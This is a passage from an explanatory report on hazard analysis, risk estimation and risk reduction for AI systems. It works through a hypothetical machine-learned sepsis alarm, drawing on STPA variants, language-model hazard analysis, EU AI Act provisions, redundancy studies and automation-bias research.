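These numbers don't show that SHARD is the better method, because the team deliberately limited STPA to human actions to avoid repeating the technical faults SHARD had found. The paper argues that either method alone would probably have missed hazards. That is plausible, but nobody ran a full analysis with each method alone. The study also focused on the procedure rather than on learning. It traced wrong values mainly to configuration, calibration and thresholds, so a similar study of Alarm B would also need a search of the training data.

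Senczyszyn and colleagues dealt with learning directly. Their method, RL-STPA, is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Ordinary STPA depends on a diagram of who controls what, and a neural network trained this way has no separate parts to draw. They therefore replaced some of the reasoning with experiments:

| STPA step | What analysts do in RL-STPA |
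|---|---|
| Purpose | The same as in ordinary STPA |
| Control structure | Divide the task into phases instead of drawing a diagram, and test the trained controller on each |
| Unsafe control actions | Examine the controller's behaviour in each phase |
| Loss scenarios | Add wind, sensor noise or delays, and study the failures |
| Safety requirements | Set limits on use, change the reward or the training, and repeat |

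The method was tested on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test flights. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees together and no wind, the rate was 90%. The drone failed mainly because it steered too weakly or too strongly.

The drone completed every flight in still air, but it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum the team had set. A test that counted only arrivals would have missed this. The evidence is too thin to support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The drone broke a safety limit in the easiest condition, and a drone that failed on 10% of flights would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The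 team planned more training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but has not yet reported whether these changes helped.

The approach could work well for Alarm B. Its maker could lower every heart rate in the test records by 20 beats a minute and count how many more sepsis cases the alarm then missed. A large increase would show that the model depends on a fast heartbeat, even if nobody on the team had thought of the drug. The maker could then ask doctors which patients have slow heart rates.

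### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, and some teams now give part of it to large language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several early tests, which had mixed results. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of the models' answers. Qi and colleagues judged only 19% to 37% of HAZOP scenarios valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

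*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, based on 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers had made for real car projects. All of them concerned a car that applies drive force when it shouldn't. Nine language models received the driving situation, described the hazard and rated the risk. Another model graded the descriptions against the engineers' answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180.

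When the prompt included worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but the best score for identifying the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.20. The paper calls the models' hazard descriptions plausible, which may well be true, but many evidently left out what made the particular situation dangerous. The models were also poor at choosing the ASIL, with a best score of 0.261 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. They made one serious error more often when asked to write out their reasoning, wrongly rating 41.0% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C as QM, up from 14.9%.

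The test included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer models may do better. It also covered a malfunction, and skill at analysing unwanted acceleration is weak evidence that a model would find a gap in Alarm B's training data.

Another approach gives the language model less freedom. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every control action and each of STPA's four types of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. In comparing the lists, an early version reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names.

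Whether engineers or the AI list hazards first may matter as much as which model they use. Siddique argues that engineers who begin with an AI's list tend to think within its categories and to doubt any hazard it left out. He estimates, without having measured it, that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the list, which leaves little for finding what is missing. Research on automation bias makes his concern credible. One remedy is for people to write their own list first and then ask the AI for gaps. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied a supplementary role of this kind in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, in which specialists used four language models to look for new failure modes in radiotherapy planning software.

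A language model would be useful to a team of engineers identifying Alarm B's hazards without a doctor. Drugs that slow the heart are textbook knowledge, so its output might well include them.

### Red-teaming and incident reports

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Khlaaf explains that in cybersecurity the term refers to a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which she would rather call boundary or stress testing. Her objection is partly about wording, but the difference matters if a company cites red-teaming as evidence that it can withstand an attack.

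Adversarial testing finds hazards best when the testers know something the developers don't. Alarm B's maker could ask experienced doctors to invent sepsis patients that the alarm would miss. A doctor who tried an elderly patient on a heart-slowing drug might expose the problem in an afternoon. One missed patient is enough to prove the hazard exists. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that the alarm is safe, since the doctors might all have tried similar patients.

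Incident databases record failures that have already happened, so analysts don't have to imagine them. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use machine learning, in which over 80% of the events involved missing or wrong input data. This is a reason to examine Alarm B's thermometers and laboratory links as carefully as its model. Reports about older devices with the same function are also useful, because a learned alarm may depend on the same equipment.

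The databases have large gaps, however. Siddique notes that companies often keep incident records private because of liability and trade secrets. People also report only what they notice. If Alarm B stays silent and a patient dies of sepsis, the staff may blame a difficult case rather than a failed alarm. False alarms are far more visible, so a maker that relied on reports could misjudge which problem was worse.

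### Why no list is complete

No method can show that analysts have found every hazard, partly because so many conditions are possible. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient could affect Alarm B, such as whether the patient takes a certain drug or has just had surgery. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. With 20,000 patients a year, the hospital would need more than 50 years to see each combination once, even if no two patients had the same combination.

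A systematic method can still miss hazards, because it depends on a description that somebody has to write. Tetteh and colleagues' tool checks every control action on its list, but a language model writes the list. If the hospital pharmacy is missing from it, the tool creates no entries for drugs. RL-STPA relies on experiments, which Senczyszyn and colleagues accept can miss rare cases and anything the simulator doesn't reproduce.

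There is also no answer key. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before release whether an analysis has found all the failures that could cause harm, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. A maker can use such differences to make a rough estimate. Suppose two teams analyse Alarm B separately, one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. If all hazards were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, the total would be about:

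N = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The combined list has 36 entries, so about four hazards would be missing. But some hazards are harder to find than others. If neither team knows much about heart drugs, both will miss that problem, and the estimate will probably be too low.

A longer list of hazards is not always better, and a second team adds most when its members have different knowledge from the first. The maker should record who took part, which conditions they tried and why they dismissed any hazard. If a hospital later reports that the system missed a patient, the maker can tell whether the team misjudged the condition or never thought of it.

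## Estimating risk and judging whether it is acceptable

To decide which hazards matter most and whether Alarm B is safe enough to sell, its maker estimates the risk from each hazard and compares the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. The calculation is short, but some of the numbers in it are guesses, and people disagree about the criteria.

### Two probabilities and a matrix

Medical device makers can split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. The split appears in Annex C of ISO 14971, according to *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among regulatory specialists.

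For Alarm B, take the hazardous situation to be a patient with sepsis for whom no alarm sounds. This happens to 200 of the hospital's 20,000 patients a year. Suppose one missed case in ten ends in serious harm:

P1 = 200 / 20,000 = 0.01

P2 = 0.1

P1 × P2 = 0.001 per patient, or 20 serious harms a year

P2 depends largely on the staff. Suppose nurses overlook 20% of sepsis patients when no alarm sounds, and half of the overlooked patients suffer serious harm. P2 is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If nurses come to rely on the alarm and overlook 30%, P2 rises to 0.15 and the yearly total rises from 20 harms to 30. Testing the model again would not reveal this increase, because the model has not changed.

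Analysts could also define the hazardous situation as beginning later, when nobody examines the patient. P1 would then be 0.002 and P2 0.5, which gives the same product. Either starting point is acceptable as long as analysts count the nurses' vigilance exactly once.

Many makers enter the result in a table like the one in MIL-STD-882E, known as a risk matrix. A small, invented one might look like this:

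| Probability of harm | Minor harm | Serious harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Acceptable | Reduce | Unacceptable |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce |

Alarm B's risk of serious harm, 1 in 1,000, falls in the middle cell of this matrix. A risk of 1.5 in 1,000 falls in the same cell, so an increase from 20 harms to 30 would not change the rating. Wide bands are common. Khlaaf rates the probability of harm from a biased language model as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a range that at Alarm B's hospital would run from 20 harmed patients to 2,000.

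The choice of unit matters even more. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a harm can look improbable for each interaction with an AI system but very probable over a year. Suppose Alarm B assesses each patient every hour for four days, or 96 times. The probability of serious harm is about 1 in 96,000 per assessment, which is acceptable under the matrix, but the probability that at least one patient suffers serious harm during the year is almost 1, which is unacceptable. The maker should therefore choose the unit before filling in the matrix. Harms per patient and harms per year are more informative here than harms per assessment.

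### Assuming that conventional software will fail

Alarm A's maker has no comparable error rate to put into P1. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, also acknowledged this difficulty, as quoted in Johner Institute's *Probability of software defects* (2023). The FDA, the American regulator, warns in its guidance that unrealistically low estimates can lead to the wrong safety measures. It suggests assuming the worst case and setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when nobody can estimate it adequately.

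Before anyone has found the lactate fault, Alarm A's maker could assume that some fault will silence the alarm for every patient. All 1,000 sepsis patients would then depend on the nurses, and 100 would suffer serious harm (1,000 × 0.1). This figure shows how much harm a complete failure could cause, but it would be the same however carefully the program was written.

A common mistake is to set the probability of harm to 1 as well. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, by Christian Kaestner, an expert on the standard's project team, uses the example of faulty software that recommends one of five drugs. One patient in a hundred is allergic to drug A. The probability that the software wrongly chooses drug A is 1 if it always chooses that drug and 0.2 if it chooses at random. Assuming that every allergic patient who takes the drug has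 a reaction, the probability of harm is 1% if the software always chooses drug A and 0.2% if it chooses at random.

Makers often rank software faults by severity because they have little basis for ranking them by probability. IEC 62304 has three safety classes, from A, where no injury is possible, to C, and the class determines how much the maker must document and test. According to the Johner Institute, unclassified software counts as class C, and a draft of the next edition has only two classes. Alarm A would probably be in class C because its failure to sound could contribute to a death.

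The guidance document IEC 80002-1 advised judging software anomalies by severity alone, which is hard to apply in a matrix that also requires a probability. On a forum for quality specialists, Agent J, who was updating a company's procedures for medical software, described scoring severity and probability from 1 to 5 and could not tell which probability to assume for an anomaly. The FDA's worst-case rule gives a probability for the software failure, but analysts still have to estimate what happens afterwards.

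### The limits of a measured error rate

Alarm B's P1 is based on a count of missed cases, which makes it look more exact than an assumed value, but the count holds only for the population tested. Wong and colleagues found hospital sepsis rates from 2.2% to 7.1%. If Alarm B detected 80% of cases at two hospitals with those lowest and highest rates, each treating 20,000 patients, the same calculation would give 9 serious harms at the first and 28 at the second. Detection can also change. If it fell to 60% after the cardiac ward opened, the original hospital would have 40 serious harms a year instead of 20.

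P2 is usually less certain than P1. If the maker knows only that between 5% and 20% of missed cases end in serious harm, the yearly total of serious harms could be anywhere from 10 to 40, even if the maker has measured detection precisely. A contributor to *Probability of Occurrence* argues that even P1 should be a distribution rather than a single number. A confidence interval can express the uncertainty from a small sample, but not the uncertainty about patients who differ from those in the sample.

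Missing data can make a risk look smaller than it is. If the test included no patients on the heart-slowing drug, the maker observed no failures among them. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone relying only on observed frequencies might put the probability of such a failure at 0, which would reward a provider for collecting less data. Someone starting from a prior estimate would not reach 0, and a cautious provider could use the upper end of the plausible range. Gasiola and colleagues recommend calculating the probability under several interpretations. This would make Alarm B's estimate less tidy but show which assumptions affect the decision.

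Assuming a probability of 1 for Alarm A is crude but cautious. Alarm B's measured rate is more useful for comparing products or versions, but it can be too high or too low.

### Four criteria for acceptable risk

Suppose the estimate of 20 serious harms a year is right. Whether that is acceptable depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | What the maker asks | Possible result for Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
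| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would further reduction cost far more than it is worth? | Fails if a cheap change would prevent five harms |
| No worse than current practice | Are patients at least as safe as they are now? | Passes if the hospital now relies on nurses alone |
| Benefit against risk | Do the benefits outweigh the remaining harm? | Passes if 800 correct alarms do enough good |
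| Fixed threshold | Is the risk below a set limit? | Passes a limit of 25 but fails a limit of 15 |

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") allows a maker to consider cost, though it gives more weight to reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe a dispute over this in medical device law. In 2010, the European Commission objected that ISO 14971 treated the legal duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" as if it meant ALARP. The 2012 European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a maker could stop reducing risk, and one piece of trade advice was to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Some cost limit is hard to avoid, because a maker can nearly always add one more safeguard. A rule that leads makers to hide their cost calculations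 also makes those calculations harder to challenge.

How much an alarm reduces harm depends on current practice. If nurses overlook 20% of the 1,000 sepsis patients and half of those overlooked suffer serious harm, the hospital has 100 serious harms a year without an alarm. Alarm B would reduce this to 20 if every correct alarm led to timely treatment. But a lower total can hide a group that becomes worse off. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients take the heart-slowing drug. Without an alarm, nurses would overlook 20% of them, and 20 would suffer serious harm. If nurses relying on Alarm B instead overlooked 30% of this group and no other patients, 30 would suffer serious harm, even though the hospital's total would have fallen from 100 to 30.

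Weighing benefit against risk can rule out some safety measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite an ISO example in which reducing an electrosurgical device's power below its effective level would make it safer but useless. The comparison can also keep a product off the market, because the product might still do patients more harm than good after its maker has reduced a risk as far as possible.

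A fixed threshold is the easiest criterion to check, but someone has to choose the number. The FDA recommends that the maker document its criteria before the first risk evaluation. Alarm B's maker could sensibly combine the criteria by setting a maximum risk for the whole hospital and for each important group of patients, then reducing the risk further while the cost was reasonable.

### Overall residual risk

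The overall residual risk also includes harm from Alarm B's 1,900 false alarms a year. If one in a thousand led to serious harm from unnecessary treatment, they would add about two harms, for a total of 22.

Simple addition doesn't always work, because reducing one risk can increase another. A lower threshold might cut Alarm B's missed cases from 200 to 150, and the resulting harms from 20 to 15. But the extra false alarms might lead nurses to ignore 20 of the 850 correct alarms. If half of those patients suffered serious harm, the total would rise from 20 harms to 25. The FDA asks makers to plan how they will weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for AI has a separate process for setting the criteria for overall residual risk.

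### What the EU rules leave to the provider

Under Article 9, the provider estimates the residual risk, chooses the criteria for an acceptable level and makes the first judgement of whether the risk meets them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Alarm B's maker has no special knowledge of those values, and it gains commercially from a lenient limit.

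During the drafting of the Act, the European Parliament proposed that providers should "reasonably" judge residual risks to be acceptable, involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and weigh risk management measures against a system's potential benefits. The adopted text of Article 9, as the European Commission reproduces it, omits all three but keeps Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", which leaves the role of cost open to dispute.

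Providers must also consider the state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC's draft describes as currently and generally accepted good practice. If most sepsis alarms on the market missed 20% of cases, a provider could argue that missing 20% was good practice. That argument would be weak if better methods were available, but the definition does not require the latest research.

Several bodies can object to a provider's judgement. An outside body assesses Alarm B before sale because it is a medical device. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reports in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that providers assess their own conformity for most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. FRA adds that public bodies responsible for protecting rights can obtain a system's documentation when they need it for their work, and can sometimes ask market surveillance authorities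 to organise technical tests. Article 9 gives patients and job applicants no such role. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that affected people and regulators should contribute to decisions about acceptable risk, because these involve value judgements that engineers have no mandate to make. Their argument is persuasive for the choice of criteria, though asking patients about every software update would be impractical.

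### The dispute over scoring fundamental rights

The AI Act applies the formula of probability and severity to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Some legal scholars, including Yeung and Bygrave, doubt that anyone can measure interference with a right this way.

Courts traditionally ask whether an interference with a right is justified. The European Convention on Human Rights, quoted by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), allows a public authority to interfere with privacy only in accordance with the law and where necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes. Earlier guidelines (EDPS, 2019) start with the importance of the objective and how well a measure would achieve it, then consider the scope and intensity of the interference. Under this approach, a low probability does not by itself justify an interference.

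There are also practical objections to scoring. Someone whose data has leaked may suffer no visible loss but still fear future misuse. Two people can experience the same interference differently. There is no common unit either. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already compare interferences when they decide whether one right outweighs another. An EU court has even awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. Analysts could therefore rank interferences from low to very high without assigning each a monetary value. MediaLaws (2025) published a matrix of this general kind, with a row for each right in the EU Charter and columns for intensity, remediation effort and likelihood.

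Ranks are useful for comparison, but multiplying them can mislead. On a scale from 1 to 4, a very severe but unlikely interference would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a moderate, occasional one would score 2 × 2 = 4, but the equal scores don't show that the two are equally bad. Even with actual quantities instead of ranks, multiplication can make an extreme but improbable harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour assessing severity before probability. They point out that the Act bans some uses, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, whatever the probability of harm. The bans support their reading, although Article 9 does not tell providers whether to assess severity or probability first.

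Alarm B shows why the order matters. Suppose 800 of the hospital's sepsis patients belong to one ethnic group and 200 to another, and the alarm detects 85% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second. It misses 120 patients in the first group and 80 in the second. The total is still 200, so the estimate is still 20 serious harms a year and doesn't reflect the unequal performance. Recording the difference separately as a risk of discrimination helps, but once the maker has measured it, the maker no longer needs to estimate its probability. The maker has to decide how serious the difference is and whether anything could justify it.

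The draft European standard also uses probability and severity to estimate risks to rights. Its annex on fundamental rights has one section on how the protection of rights varies and another on setting acceptability criteria for interferences. This suggests that its drafters did not expect the criteria for physical harm to apply unchanged to rights. The annex is informative, so providers may treat it as advice.

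FRA's interpretation removes part of the conflict. FRA treats any potential interference with a fundamental right as a risk. It expects providers to assess these risks and courts to decide whether a violation has occurred, so a low risk score would not make an interference lawful.

Providers may struggle to produce useful scores. FRA interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts in fields such as education, recruitment and policing. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way, and nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education. A matrix that lists every right would at least prompt them to consider the ones they had overlooked. But it could also make guesses by people who know little about those rights look more precise than they are. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that providers allowed to choose the method could engage in "risk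 hacking" by picking whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. It is therefore safer to use scores to decide which interferences need closer legal examination than to justify skipping that examination.

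## Measures that reduce the risk

When Alarm B's maker judges a risk too high, it has to decide what to change. MIL-STD-882E and Article 9 both rank the options in an order engineers call the hierarchy of control: removing the hazard by design if possible, then adding protection, and only then relying on information and training. The ranking reflects how much each measure depends on people. A corrected program works on every shift, but an instruction helps only if a tired nurse remembers it. Fifty of the hospital's sepsis patients a year have no lactate result. If nurses were told to look for missing results and did so nine times out of ten, they would still overlook five of these patients.

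### The hierarchy applied to both alarms

| Level | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | **Simpler functions:** the program accepts lactate in one unit only. **Partitioning:** the alarm runs apart from the software that draws charts, so a crash there can't stop it | **Narrower use:** the maker excludes cardiac wards. **Better data:** it adds records of patients on heart-slowing drugs. **Training changes:** it penalises missed cases more heavily |
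| Protection | **Interlock:** the screen can't show "no sign of sepsis" unless both readings are present. **Watchdog:** a separate timer alerts the ward if the program stops running. **Redundancy:** a second computer takes over if the first breaks | **Input checks:** the alarm rejects impossible readings. **Abstention:** it shows "not assessed" for unfamiliar patients. **Output filter:** a written rule overrides silence when lactate is very high. **Fallback:** a simpler alarm takes over |
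| Information and training | Nurses learn what "not assessed" means | Nurses learn that the alarm misses one case in five |

Human oversight belongs in both lower rows, because a nurse needs a way to override the alarm and the training to know when to use it.

Alarm B's maker can use every measure in the Alarm A column, since most of its product is ordinary software. The main difference is in the top row: Alarm A's maker can remove the lactate fault completely, but Alarm B has to predict an illness from uncertain signs, and no design can guarantee that it catches every case. Its safety therefore depends more on protective measures and on the staff.

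### Why a fix to a learned model is harder to check

A programmer corrects the lactate fault by finding and changing the line that turns a missing result into zero. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line. For a test patient with no lactate result, the old program reports nothing and the new one reports "not assessed". The fix works because the failure has what ISO 26262, as quoted by Khlaaf, calls a "certain cause", which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design or something else that produced it. Engineers can still misidentify the cause, as AECL did when it blamed a switch for the Therac-25 overdoses.

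Suppose Alarm B's maker learns about the heart-slowing drug, adds medication to the model's inputs and retrains it with more records of patients on the drug. Retraining can change all of the model's internal numbers, including those that affect other patients. The new version might catch 150 of the 200 cases that the old one missed, but miss 40 that the old one caught. Total misses would fall from 200 to 90, but those 40 patients would be worse off, and the maker couldn't trace the cause to a line of code. It would find those patients only by comparing the two versions' results case by case.

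Filters can also reduce one kind of error while adding another. If a chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers in every 10,000, a learned filter that stops 90% of dangerous answers but also blocks 2% of harmless ones would stop nine dangerous answers and withhold about 200 harmless ones, some of which a patient may have needed. A filter made of written rules is easier to check, so it is usually the better choice for protection where it can do the job. A reviewer can read a rule such as "never stay silent when lactate is above 4", and a tester can confirm that it works, even though nobody can read the model behind it.

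### Lowering Alarm B's threshold

The quickest way to catch more cases is to make Alarm B sound at a lower score. Suppose the maker lowers the threshold until the alarm detects 90% of sepsis cases, which doubles the false alarms:

| Per year | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 800 | 900 |
| Cases missed | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Alarms per day | 7 | 13 |
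| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 19% |

Each additional case caught comes with 19 additional false alarms. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to answer an alarm, the 2,000 extra alarms take 500 hours a year. That is little time for finding 100 more patients with a deadly illness, so the nurses' time is not the main objection.

The effect on nurses' attention is more serious. The chance that ten alarms in a row are all false is about 3% with the original threshold and 12% with the lower one, and a nurse who has just answered ten false alarms may not hurry to the eleventh. Under the earlier assumptions about harm, the lower threshold prevents 10 serious harms a year, but that benefit disappears if nurses leave 20 of the 900 correct alarms (one in 45) unanswered and nobody examines those patients.

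Real alarms put similar demands on staff. In the study by Wong and colleagues, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the Epic model had sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases. The model also recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alerts were correct when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but only about 4% were correct when they counted every prediction separately. The lower figure means 24 false alerts for each true one, which the researchers considered probably unsustainable. Many of the trainee doctors surveyed for *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

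Wong and colleagues simulated one remedy, suppressing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. But a nurse who wrongly dismisses the first alert then gets no reminder while the patient deteriorates. Alarm B's maker could allow another alert within the eight hours if the patient's score rises sharply.

A sepsis alert could also use two thresholds. A high score would trigger an alarm, and a moderate one would put the patient on a list for the next round. Whether this helps depends on the ward. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes thresholds as trade-offs that vary with the setting and the available staff. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review, studies do not consistently address who should receive an alert or what score should trigger escalation. The review also suggests that the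 benefit of TREWS, a sepsis alert in clinical use, may depend heavily on how promptly clinicians confirm the alert.

### Redundancy and shared errors

A hospital might buy a second alarm and respond if either one sounds. Engineers have long used redundancy against random failures, because two pumps rarely break on the same day. For software, the equivalent is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority result. The reliability calculation for this method assumes that the versions fail independently.

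*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Their individual failure rates implied about 126 such cases if failures were independent.

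The faults that versions had in common came mostly from misunderstandings the programmers shared. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that software that uses voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that voting is useless. Their programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others.

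In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Forty-eight versions passed the entry tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the paper presents as strong evidence for the method. However, the average overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting is good at overruling a single bad program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, because many versions contained the same geometrical mistake.

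AI models that answer questions directly also often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

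Testing models in pairs can also underestimate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so voting could not have produced the right answer to any of these. The correlations between pairs had predicted shared failures on only about 2.3% of problems.

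Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the second alarm also misses 20% of sepsis cases. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both alarms miss 40 of the 1,000 patients. If they always miss the same patients, ρ is 1 and the second alarm adds nothing. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.36 for language models from the same family, which would leave 98 patients without an alarm. For models from different families it was 0.26, which would leave 82. But across their tests, choosing a different family did not reliably reduce shared errors, partly because some of the models were less accurate. A hospital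 should therefore not assume that an alarm from another company is a good backup.

A second alarm can be worth adding even if it partly duplicates the first. If the false alarms were also correlated at 0.36, and each alarm had Alarm B's false-alarm rate, the pair would catch about 900 cases and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Lowering Alarm B's threshold to catch the same number would raise 3,800 false alarms. The 0.36 correlation comes from language models judging written claims, so it only illustrates the calculation, and the hospital would need to measure the correlation between its own alarms.

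The average also hides the patients who matter most here. Alarm A sounds only if the heart rate is above 90, so a drug that slows the heart could silence both Alarm A and Alarm B. People wrote Alarm A's rule without using training data, but that does not prevent this shared failure. A more useful backup for Alarm B would rely on different evidence, such as blood pressure or a nurse's observation that the patient seems confused.

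### Runtime checks and fallbacks

Instead of taking a vote, a system can compare the results of two programs and enter a safe state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Because each system had a safe state, neither had to determine which program was right. Neither system offered protection when both programs produced the same wrong result.

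Alarm B has no safe default equivalent to a red signal, because silence is dangerous and constant alarms soon become dangerous too. The closest option is a "not assessed" result with a request for a nurse to examine the patient. Ordinary code can trigger this result when a temperature is impossible, a laboratory result is too old or the units have changed. The alarm can also abstain when a patient differs too much from those in the training records. If it abstained for 5% of patients, nurses would have about three extra patients a day to examine. The maker has to limit abstention, because an alarm that abstained on every difficult case would look very accurate on the rest while leaving the difficult cases to nurses.

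These checks detect unusual inputs rather than wrong outputs. A sepsis patient on the heart-slowing drug may have a normal heart rate. If the model doesn't receive medication data, neither an input check nor a measure of unfamiliarity is likely to flag the case.

If Alarm B's server fails, the ward could fall back on Alarm A. The screen would have to show which alarm is running, because nurses who think Alarm B is running may expect a warning that Alarm A can't give. The last fallback is the nurses' rounds, which work only if nurses kept doing them while the alarm was working.

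### What a human overseer needs

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out five conditions that an overseer needs in order to notice a problem and act on it. For a nurse using Alarm B, they might mean the following:

| Condition | What the nurse needs |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The screen shows the readings behind the score and how old they are |
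| The nurse can detect it | "Not assessed" looks different from "no sign of sepsis" |
| The nurse can interpret it | Training covers the kinds of patient the alarm tends to miss |
| The nurse is able to act | The nurse may call a doctor even if the alarm is silent |
| The action is feasible | There are enough staff to examine 13 flagged patients a day |

A product can meet the first two conditions, but the last two depend on the hospital. Oversight can therefore fail on an understaffed ward even if the maker has designed the screen well.

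### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, so these figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

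Training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six fictional patients. Those offered correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with deliberate errors for three of the patients scored 73.3%. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages may understate the effect on those who read it. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

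In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. An AI that is usually right can thus improve decisions overall while making some of them worse.

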